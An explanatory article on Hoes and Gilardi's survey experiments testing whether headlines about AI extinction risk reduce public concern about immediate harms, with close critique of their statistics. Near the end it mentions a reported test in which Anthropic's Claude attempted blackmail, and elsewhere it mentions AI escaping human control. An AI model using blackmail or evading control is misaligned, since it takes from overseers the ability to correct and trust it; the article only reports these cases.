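# Emma Hoes on whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms

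## What is the distraction claim, and why did Emma Hoes test it?

Emma Hoes is a political scientist at the University of Zurich who studies how people react to news and to warnings about it. She and her colleague Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI destroying humanity makes people worry less about the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that it does not, at least not consistently. The short paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), is based on three survey experiments that randomly assigned headlines to 10,800 participants.

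Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, for instance because advanced systems escape human control. Immediate harms are the damage AI does now or soon, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi note that the two are not mutually exclusive, but people still tend to present them in public debate as rival narratives, or coherent stories about what AI will do and which dangers matter.

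The people who tell these stories are loosely labeled "AI safety" if they work mainly on catastrophic risk and "AI ethics" if they work mainly on immediate harms, though many people fit neither label. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) more bluntly calls the two groups "doomsayers" and "reformers". In its account, doomsayers imagine machines enslaving people as in *The Matrix*, while reformers point to contractors in Kenya who do traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay.

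### The claim as critics put it

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2016 comment in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo for the concern that misguided fears about AI could send resources in unproductive directions. The worry became a public quarrel in early May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, resigned from Google and warned that AI could learn how to destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

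Critics objected to the words "global priority". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the next day, accepted that extinction would be bad but questioned whether it was as pressing as a pandemic still under way, or a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. It also argued that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them ought to shut down their data centres at once.

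In June the editors of *Nature* joined in, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The philosopher Huw Price quotes the passage in order to attack it (Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*). The editors likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Whittaker said more bluntly that "ghost stories are contagious" in an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted by The Living Library.

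Later in the year Alex Hanna, who researches AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender made the angriest version of the claim in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat of AI, and called its potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". They argued that corporate laboratories put out pseudoscientific reports that misdirect regulators. *Scientific American* ran the article in print under the headline "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

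Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, was more measured. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2023), she objected to playing down existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She added that she did not oppose efforts to prevent lethal AI systems. Critics have continued to defend the distraction claim. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

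These critics do not all worry about the same people being distracted. Buolamwini writes about money and legislators. Hanna and Bender address both regulators and "the broader public." The academic ethicists in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* think that projections of far-off disaster, and the reporters who invite them, serve the public badly. Hoes and Gilardi could test only the effect on the public.

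### Attention, speculation and motive

The distraction claim combines three assertions, and someone can accept one without accepting the others. The first is that attention is finite, so worrying about extinction leaves less worry for bias or job losses. The second is that existential risk is speculative, so the diverted attention is wasted. The third is that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, which supposedly explains why they keep it up.

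An experiment with headlines can test only the claim about attention. A company may push a story for selfish reasons, and the story may still not change what people worry about.

Whether extinction risk is speculative affects whether a shift of attention towards it, if there is one, counts as a distraction. Someone who thought extinction fairly likely would call the same shift a correction. Price's principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so some attention to extinction is justified even at low odds. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent, if AI reaches human-level intelligence, but their experiments don't test whether that estimate is right.

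Price also asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same argument from the safety side in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. That reply works only if people can care about both in practice, so the argument is again about attention.

### Finite attention or spreading fear

Most critics asserted that attention shifts without explaining how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers gave the fullest explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an article in the magazine *Noema*.

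They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and money goes to whatever a society has named as a priority. Attention is also limited, and it concentrates on a few topics because people take cues from each other about what to attend to. Extinction has an unfair advantage in competing for these resources. If its harm counts as infinite, multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so extinction outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. (They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God whatever the odds.) Regulators who have extinction in mind then write rules for it, and those rules may fit present problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of models make sense against a runaway system but could get in the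 way of transparency or of action against monopolies.

From this Richards and colleagues conclude that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true". Scarcity alone would not produce that asymmetry, since under a fixed budget, spending on either leaves less for the other. It must come from the unusual attention that extinction attracts, together with their belief that work on present harms would also help prevent distant ones. They do not use the motive argument. They think most researchers who warn of existential risk are sincere, and one of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

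The essay concedes that discussion of rogue superintelligence could at least draw the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, though it warns that this may backfire. Taken further, the concession becomes a rival prediction that fear of one AI danger spreads to the others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes extinction seriously, thinks this is obviously what to expect. Learning a new reason to fear something does not usually make its other dangers seem smaller. On this account, a frightening headline can make a reader more negative about AI in general, rather than drawing on a fixed amount of worry that has to be divided among its dangers.

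The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about a person who has just read five headlines about extinction. That person's concern about bias and misinformation should fall if attention to one danger leaves less for others, and rise if fear of one danger spreads to others. It might also stay the same, if people think about the dangers separately. Hoes and Gilardi set out to test the *Noema* argument's prediction about the public. Much of the rest of that argument is about legislatures and funders, which a survey of individuals can't test.

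### Hoes's earlier work on side effects

Before she studied the distraction claim, Hoes had spent years on a similar question about misinformation. After master's degrees in Amsterdam and Barcelona, she was a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute in Florence from 2018 to 2021, according to the University of Zurich's *Dr. Emma Hoes*. Her thesis (Hoes (2021), *The remedy worse than the sickness?*) compared the harm of misinformation with the harm of media attention to it and of interventions against it. She argued that the attention was out of proportion to the problem. To test this, she asked which does most to foster false beliefs, lower trust and make people doubt verified facts: misinformation itself, coverage of misinformation, partisan news, or a lesson in media literacy.

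The best-known result of this line of work is Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong simulated social media posts with fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage of misinformation, and then asked them to rate true and false claims. Almost all the interventions reduced belief in the false claims. In the United States and Poland they mostly reduced belief in the true ones as well; in Hong Kong the effects were not statistically significant. Versions that the team had redesigned to avoid this side effect did hardly any better. The effects were also brief: when the team went back to the American participants a week later, they had gone. (An *Author Correction* of July 2024 added funding from Facebook's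 parent company, Meta, to the paper's declaration of competing interests.)

Like the misinformation study, the AI study tests whether warning people about one thing has a harmful side effect on something related. In the misinformation study, doubt about false claims spread to true ones. Distraction would be a different kind of effect, in which concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Doubt and worry may be too different for the earlier result to suggest anything about AI, but if it does, it is closer to the idea that fear of one danger spreads to others.

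Hoes is still at Zurich. Her department's University of Zurich CV gives her post as postdoctoral research fellow on PRODIGI, a project on digital democracy with European Research Council money, and names "interventions that backfire" among her interests. The University of Zurich also lists her as the lecturer for a course that runs until 15 December 2026. She has kept up the theme of her thesis, down to the title: a talk by Hoes (2026) on the side effects of fighting misinformation was called *The Cure Worse Than the Disease?*

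### The call for evidence on AI narratives

Gilardi, for his part, had been working on stories about AI. In October 2024 he published a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour* with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes, which Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises. They distinguished four narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images:

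- Future systems could slip out of human control, with human extinction among the possible results.
- Development should go as fast as possible, because the benefits are large and the risks minimal (the "effective accelerationist" view).
- Current threats, such as deepfakes, environmental costs and unequal access, deserve priority over speculative ones.
- Governance should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

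News coverage of AI had surged in 2023, and by their count 46 percent of articles on generative AI were negative. They warned that a dominant narrative can skew research priorities and policy agendas, and that commercial or political interests may be behind it. This is a general version of the distraction claim that blames no one in particular. They said it needed independent research, and the PNAS paper cites their comment to support the point that too little is known about the effects of such narratives. The comment did not prompt the experiments, since Hoes and Gilardi had fielded the last of the three in June 2024, four months before it came out.

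### What Hoes and Gilardi say about the result

The paper's title states without qualification that the narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful and says that debate about distant dangers does "not automatically" make people less alert to current ones. Her wording there fits the evidence better, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, which leaves room for it in some settings. Gilardi added in the same release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" That is close to the last of the four narratives, but it is advice rather than something the experiments establish.

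Hoes took a different tone on Bluesky, a social network, where she announced on 17 April 2025 that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". Gilardi wrote of "speculative existential risks" in a post that day, and the phrase "largely speculative" appears in the paper. Neither of them is arguing that existential risk is likely, and Hoes's profile on the site reads "Challenging alarmist views on AI and disinformation". She rejects one particular charge against people who warn of extinction, but she can still think their warnings are overblown.

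Mowshowitz found the phrase "sci-fi doom" obnoxious but accepted the finding, reasoning that if the phrase showed a bias, it was against the people the result helps. His reasoning has some merit, since a researcher who thinks extinction talk is silly has little reason to clear it of doing harm. But Hoes has made a career of arguing that alarm about the media tends to go beyond the evidence, and the distraction claim is itself an alarm about the media, so she may have had biases in both directions.

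## How did the experiments work, and what did they find?

Most participants in the experiments first read five news headlines about AI, each with the short opening passage of its article. They were randomly assigned to see only headlines about existential risk, only headlines about AI's benefits, or only headlines about immediate harms, which include discrimination and misinformation in the University of Zurich's account. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

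People who often read about extinction in ordinary life probably differ from people who don't, for instance in their politics or interest in technology, and those differences could explain why the two groups worry about different things. Randomly assigning people to read different headlines makes the groups alike on average at the start. If their ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the headlines are the likely cause.

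### Real headlines in one style

Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and lead texts and prompted ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would match in style and political slant. If one group had read a tabloid's warning about killer robots and another a trade magazine's report on biased hiring software, nobody could tell whether differences in their answers came from the danger described, the writing, or readers' guesses about each outlet's politics. The rewritten headlines are in the paper's appendix.

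The matching applies only to the three groups that read something. The control group read nothing, so comparisons with it also include any effect of reading AI news at all.

The three sets of headlines roughly correspond to three of the four narratives that Gilardi and his co-authors described later that year. The benefits headlines match least closely, because the accelerationist narrative also includes a case for developing AI quickly. No group read headlines that presented existential and immediate risks as a joint problem, which is the fourth narrative. The experiments therefore tested talk of extinction on its own, which is the kind critics object to.

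### Why there were three studies

| Study | Start | Participants | Main ratings | Other questions introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1–5) | Ranking of risks by impact, a petition, other societal issues, conspiracies, falsehoods unrelated to AI |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1–10) | Ranking by likelihood, support for AI policies, AI's perceived power, feelings toward AI |
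| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5 and 1–10), likelihood and impact (1–10) | None |

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They barred anyone who had taken part in an earlier study, so no participant had already seen a previous set of headlines.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate how likely it was that AI would cause, or "be capable of causing", the issue in each statement. Those are two different questions, so someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't might answer with a 5 or a 1, depending on which part of the wording they notice. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the item mixed up how probable people thought an outcome was with how much it would matter.

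For Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether an outcome would occur "within the next ten years") and impact (how significant it would be if it did). A single question about capability might miss a distraction effect, because extinction headlines could make bias seem trivial by comparison without making it seem any less common.

After Study 2, the researchers were unsure how well participants were distinguishing between capability, likelihood and impact. Just over three weeks later, in Study 3, they asked a larger sample for all three ratings, to see whether the earlier results would hold up and to separate the ratings more clearly. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 had rated one randomly chosen statement from each category (existential risks, immediate harms and benefits). In Study 3 everyone rated all the statements, in random order, so a person's score for immediate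 harms no longer depended on whether they were asked about, say, deepfakes or job losses.

Before collecting the data, Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses: 18 for Study 1, 27 for Study 2 and 24 for Study 3. Each set included the distraction hypothesis. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to find a pattern in the results and present it as what they had been looking for. It doesn't prevent changes between studies. Hoes and Gilardi made several, and recorded them in the plan for each new study.

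They also checked that people treat the two kinds of risk as different things, because it would make little sense to ask whether one worry crowds out another if people had only a single general worry about AI. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together. The existential statements fell into one cluster and the immediate ones into another. Separate clusters can still be related, so this result alone doesn't rule out either distraction or fear that spreads from one danger to the next.

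### Which dangers people rated higher

In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they thought the immediate harms were more likely to occur. They also rated AI's benefits above existential risks on both capability and likelihood. They considered ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses the most pressing risks, and Hoes and Gilardi report that this was true even among people who had just read about existential threats.

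The ten-year window may explain part of the gap in likelihood, since a person can fear extinction in 2060 and still think it unlikely by 2034. But it can't explain the gap in capability, because that question had no time limit.

People rated the impact of the three categories about equally, although extinction would seem far worse than a biased decision or a lost job. Hoes and Gilardi take the ratings as a whole to mean that people are not mainly concerned with existential risk and hold a "balanced view of immediate risks and benefits". They may be right, but a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to show how much worse one very bad outcome is than another. Two categories can both average 8 even among people who would find it easy to choose between them.

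Testing the distraction hypothesis requires knowing whether the headlines changed the ratings, which the results so far don't show. Even if every group worried more about bias than about extinction, reading about extinction could still have made people worry less about bias.

### How to read the estimates

Hoes and Gilardi estimated the changes with linear regressions. Each coefficient, written as β, is the difference in average rating between people who read a set of headlines and people in the control group. In Study 1, for example, people who read existential-risk headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential risks 0.28 points higher on average than the control group did, on a 1–5 scale (β = 0.28). The average would rise by the same amount if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point, say from 3 to 4, and the rest didn't change their ratings. A negative coefficient means that the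 readers gave lower ratings than the control group.

Coefficients on the two scales are not directly comparable. The 1–5 scale spans four points and the 1–10 scale spans nine, so a shift of 0.25 on the first is proportionally the same as a shift of about 0.56 on the second.

Each coefficient comes with a P value. In Study 3, the effect of the same headlines on the same rating, this time on the 1–10 scale, had a coefficient of 0.31 and a P value of 0.04. If the headlines made no difference, and the other assumptions behind the calculation held, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. Because the calculation assumes that the headlines had no effect, it can't give the probability that this is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns against reading such a P value as a 4 percent chance of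 no effect.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. This threshold is tolerable for a single test, but false alarms become more likely as the number of tests grows. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, calculate that with 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. The same formula gives 97 percent for 69 tests. Researchers therefore often use adjusted P values, which are raised to account for the number of tests.

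The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every P value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. It is strict and can hide real effects. A milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, is meant to limit the share of false alarms among the results that a researcher declares significant. It ranks the P values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank, so the smallest gets the full Bonferroni correction and the largest stays the same. In Jafari and Ansari-Pour's example with ten tests, the third-smallest P value is 0.006. Bonferroni raises it to 0.06, which is no longer significant, while the milder method raises it only to 0.02.

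Hoes and Gilardi don't name their method of adjusting P values in the body of the paper, but it can't be plain Bonferroni. They adjust one P value from 0.27 to 0.56, and Bonferroni would have raised it to 1 with as few as four tests. Their numbers look more like the milder method, which raises large P values less steeply than small ones.

If so, the result above with a P value of 0.04 has an adjusted value of 0.25. A researcher who accepted every result with an adjusted value of 0.25 or lower should expect up to about a quarter of them to be false alarms. Most researchers would find that too many, so a finding that looked significant by itself is weak evidence after accounting for the other tests.

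### What the existential-risk headlines changed

The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. A P value of 0.00 is rounded from a value below 0.005.

| Rating | Study and scale | Coefficient | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1–5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
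| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1–10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Study 3, 1–5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Study 3, 1–10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Study 3, 1–10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
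| Likelihood, immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Study 3, 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the 1–5 scale, the effect was nearly the same in February and June, and it remained after adjustment both times. This matters for interpreting the rest of the table, because five headlines about extinction would be unlikely to change people's views on bias if they hadn't changed their views on extinction.

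The effect is modest, and it was weaker on the longer scale, where a shift of 0.31 covers only a little over half as much of the range as 0.25 does on the shorter one. The same happened with immediate harms, where the shift was 0.12 on the short scale and 0.14 on the long one, so the answer format seems to have made some difference. The body of the paper has no coefficients for how likely or how significant people thought existential risks were. Hoes and Gilardi write in their summary that the narratives increase concern about catastrophe, but the estimates they give for this are all about capability.

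The distraction hypothesis predicts negative estimates in the seven rows on immediate harms, but only one is negative. In Study 1, the headlines about extinction made people rate AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. This is the only one of the seven estimates whose p-value stays below 0.05 after adjustment. The result fits the rival idea that fear of one AI danger spreads to others. Study 3 gives that idea only weak support, because its two estimates were positive but not close to significant after adjustment.

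Asking about likelihood and impact separately mattered in Study 2. Compared with the control group, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as 0.36 points more likely but their impact as 0.42 points lower. A single question combining the two might have shown almost no effect. After adjustment, the evidence for the rise in likelihood is weak. The fall in perceived impact is the only result that suggests distraction, and its adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold, which Jafari and Ansari-Pour point out is only a convention.

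Neither result was replicated in Study 3. The estimate for impact changed sign, to 0.11, and the one for likelihood shrank to 0.07. Hoes and Gilardi describe the likelihood result as "no effect". Greenland and colleagues object to this common but loose shorthand because a high P value means only that the data are compatible with zero, as well as with a range of other values. The differences in Study 3 were small and in the direction opposite to distraction, and chance could easily have produced them.

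The same design could test for distraction in reverse, by checking whether reading about bias and misinformation makes people less concerned about extinction. That comparison would be interesting, at least for public attention, because the *Noema* essay claims that "the converse is not true." Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings of all four groups in Study 3, but the coefficients in their text are all for the existential-risk headlines.

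### The other outcomes and the stated conclusion

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, but the body of the paper gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Several of the other outcomes bear on distraction more directly than ratings do. Study 1 had people rank risks by impact, and Study 2 added a ranking by likelihood. In a ranking, one risk can rise only if another falls, whereas someone rating risks separately can give them all a 9. Study 1 also asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, which is closer to action than an opinion is. It also asked how important other societal issues were, which could show whether worries about AI crowd out unrelated concerns. Study 2 added questions about support for AI governance and policies, the closest the experiments come to addressing the critics'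 worry about regulation.

From the three main ratings, Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no "consistent evidence" that talk of existential risk "systematically" distracts people from putting immediate harms first. Both qualifiers are needed, because they acknowledge in the same paragraph that some of the evidence suggested a fall in perceived impact. In their closing discussion, they drop the qualifiers and write that exposure to these narratives "does not reduce concern for immediate harms", a stronger claim than the estimate from Study 2 supports.

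## How much can the null result bear?

Hoes and Gilardi looked for distraction and mostly didn't find it, which is not the same as showing that there is none. The effect may be real, but their study may have been too small, or its data too variable, to detect it. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, an article about research in the life sciences, scientists keep confusing failure to find an effect with evidence of its absence despite long-standing warnings, perhaps because they often need to show that an effect is absent or negligible. Hoes and Gilardi needed to show this because they claim in their paper's title that the effect is absent.

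An experiment can show that any difference is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. In the usual method, which Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017), researchers choose the smallest effect worth caring about, preferably in advance, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Choosing that margin is the main difficulty, according to *Replication of null results*. Here it would be the smallest fall in concern about immediate harms that should trouble anyone who warns about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi don't propose a margin in their article.

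### How large a drop Study 3 leaves open

The article gives enough numbers to work out roughly what Study 3 rules out. The intervals below are this report's approximate calculations from the paper's rounded figures, not Hoes and Gilardi's own. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance* points out that anyone who knows an estimate and its P value can recover the confidence interval, and the calculations rely on this.

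In a large sample, the P value depends on how many standard errors separate the coefficient from zero. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another.) For the perceived impact of immediate harms, the P value of 0.45 corresponds to about 0.755 standard errors. The coefficient is 0.11, so one standard error is 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.18 to 0.40. Loosely, the data are reasonably compatible with true effects in this range.

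| Rating of immediate harms, Study 3 (1–10) | Coefficient | Approximate standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.40 |
| Likelihood | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.39 |

Rounding in the published figures could move the ends by about 0.02. A drop much over 0.2 points is therefore unlikely in that study.

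A drop of that size is not negligible when the headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks by only 0.31 points on the same ten-point scale. A fall of 0.15 in the perceived impact of immediate harms would be about half as large, and it lies well inside the interval. The capability rating for immediate harms allows a more direct comparison, and the result is less favorable to the distraction hypothesis because the interval stops at −0.11, about a third of the rise in the existential rating.

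The result of a formal test would depend on the margin chosen. With a margin of 0.2 points, Study 3 would rule out a larger drop on all three ratings, but with a margin of 0.1 it would do so only for capability. Both margins are illustrations picked after the results were known, whereas Lakens advises setting them beforehand. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends giving the interval and stating whether it includes values of practical importance. Here, that would mean replacing "do not distract" with the more qualified conclusion that Study 3 makes a large distraction effect from a few headlines unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

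### The contrary result in Study 2

Study 2 is harder to fit in. Its estimate for the impact of immediate harms, −0.42, is 0.53 points below the 0.11 in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi report its P value as 0.00, so its standard error can't be more than about 0.15. By the same rough arithmetic, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in about one in 90 pairs of studies, or less often. That makes the gap look somewhat rarer than it is, because this pair was chosen for being the most discordant, but chance still doesn't readily explain the difference.

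Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. This difference may have contributed to the gap between the results, perhaps because extinction headlines distract British readers and not American ones, but it is a poor explanation for the whole gap. If the Americans in Study 2 had responded like those in Study 3, with a rise of 0.11, British ratings would have had to fall by about 0.95 points to bring the average change down to −0.42. That would be about three times the effect the headlines had on existential-risk ratings in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in a public archive, so anyone could compare the two countries directly.

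The questionnaires also differed, with each person rating one immediate harm in Study 2 and all of them in Study 3. Rating the full list might have reminded people in every group of dangers they hadn't been thinking about, and so hidden the effect of five headlines. In that case, the list should also have weakened the effect on existential risks, but it barely did. For those risks, perceived capability rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale in Study 1, with one statement per category, and by 0.25 in Study 3, with all of them. Judgments of impact could still be more sensitive to the list than judgments of capability.

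Study 3 does not simply overrule Study 2 either. It had more participants, but its standard error for impact was at least as large as the upper limit for Study 2's. The precision-weighted average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.06. The two results disagree too much for this average to deserve much trust, but the combined evidence on impact leans slightly towards distraction, even though Study 3 found none.

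A real fall in the impact rating might also be weaker evidence of distraction than it seems. Someone who has just been thinking about human extinction may reserve the 10 for that and lower biased hiring software from an 8 to a 7. That person is using the scale differently, and may be as willing as before to support a law against biased hiring.

### What the correction for many tests costs

Adjusting P values protects against false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. This is usually worthwhile when researchers claim to have found an effect, but it is more awkward when they claim there is none, because the error to worry about is then missing a real effect.

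Most researchers would have readily accepted the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 if they had tested only that. Adjusting for the number of tests raised its P value just above the usual threshold. Hoes and Gilardi were right to adjust, because they tested many things, and doing so also weakened the evidence that extinction headlines *raise* concern about immediate harms. But if distraction is real and small, a reader who counts only the results that remain significant after adjustment will underestimate it.

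Study 3 would often have missed a small effect even without adjustment. If the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.2 points, a study with that standard error would get a significant result only a little over a quarter of the time, so the intervals are a better guide than the number of significant results.

### Five headlines and years of coverage

These results show only how people answered just after reading five headlines with their opening lines. The critics had in mind a public that hears about extinction for months or years. Repetition might build up a distraction effect too small to detect in one sitting, or it might do nothing because readers get used to the warnings. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of prominent extinction stories, so any distraction those stories had already caused would affect every group and not show up in a comparison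 between them.

News coverage could also distract in a way the experiments don't reproduce. An editor who runs a story about extinction may have no room for one about wrongful arrests. In the experiments, extinction headlines displaced nothing, because the control group read nothing. A comparison between people who read about extinction and people who read about immediate harms would imitate displacement. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but their text doesn't give an estimate of the difference between them.

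The effect of reading any AI news could also mask distraction. Suppose reading about AI at all adds 0.2 points to concern about immediate harms, and the focus on extinction subtracts 0.1. The experiment would then show a rise of 0.1 despite the distraction. A group that read neutral articles about AI would have helped to separate the two effects.

The rating questions also make distraction easy to avoid. The critics argue that attention is scarce, and respondents who rate each danger separately don't have to choose between them. The rankings would have been a better test, but the body of the paper leaves out their results.

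Finally, balancing paid volunteers for ideology and gender doesn't make them representative in other respects. They also answered in the first half of 2024. AI systems can do far more now, so readers may react differently to a headline about losing control of them.

The experiments are still informative. If talk of extinction strongly and immediately reduced people's other worries, 10,800 participants should have been enough to show it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, interprets the finding in much the same way, as counting against a "simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leaving questions about institutions open.

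### Does "more likely" mean "more concerned"?

Hoes and Gilardi also write that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones, and Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's press release that respondents are "much more worried" about the immediate risks. But none of the three main questions asked how concerned or worried respondents were.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this step. On his reading, the ratings show only that people consider existential risks less likely, which is reasonable when the immediate harms are already happening. He has a point, because concern depends on severity as well as probability. A homeowner will say that a dripping tap is far more likely than a house fire and still buy fire insurance. Hoes and Gilardi describe the severity ratings for the two kinds of risk as roughly equal, though Mowshowitz thought the rating was higher for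 existential risk. The lower likelihood rating might well mean that people worry less about existential risk, but that is an inference.

The same gap affects the test of distraction. If talk of extinction makes bias look trivial, the effect should appear more in how much people think bias matters than in whether they think AI can cause it. Of the three ratings, impact comes closest to measuring how much bias matters to people, but the studies disagree on impact. The most consistent evidence against distraction comes from the capability ratings.

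### Whether fear of one danger spreads

Mowshowitz went further than the paper in another direction, taking the results to show that extinction headlines clearly increase concern about immediate harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms do. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but three of those six come from a single sample and ten-point scale, and their intervals all include zero. The likelihood estimate in Study 2 was larger, but it didn't replicate in Study 3.

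His best evidence is the capability rating on the five-point scale. It rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and by 0.12 in Study 3 (approximate unadjusted interval 0.02 to 0.22). A small rise in two separate samples is decent evidence that extinction headlines make AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms.

That could reflect a belief that AI is powerful rather than a spread of fear. A reader who has just learned that AI might escape human control may conclude that AI is powerful, and therefore more capable of both good and harm. If ratings of AI's capability to produce benefits rose by a similar amount, perceived power would be the better explanation. Hoes and Gilardi measured those ratings, and in Study 2 they also asked about AI's power directly, but the article's text has no coefficients for either.

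It has none for the reverse effect either, so it can't settle whether headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about extinction. A null result in one direction doesn't imply a null result in the other. People who already doubt that extinction is possible might take a story about biased software as a reminder of AI's "real" problems, and people reading about extinction have no obvious equivalent reaction. Mowshowitz claims that extinction headlines raise concern at least as much as headlines about the harms themselves, but that claim rests only on the plotted averages.

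### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study or a formal reply to it. Two later experiments address parts of the question.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, containing excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which its model Claude attempted blackmail. Readers answered questions before and after reading, and the analysis covers the 97 who passed a comprehension test.

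Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Hou and colleagues judged the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favored a shift by about 147,000 to 1 for opinion of AI's effect on society and about 37 to 1 for confidence in safety testing. A longer and more vivid text can evidently change people's general view of AI in one sitting.

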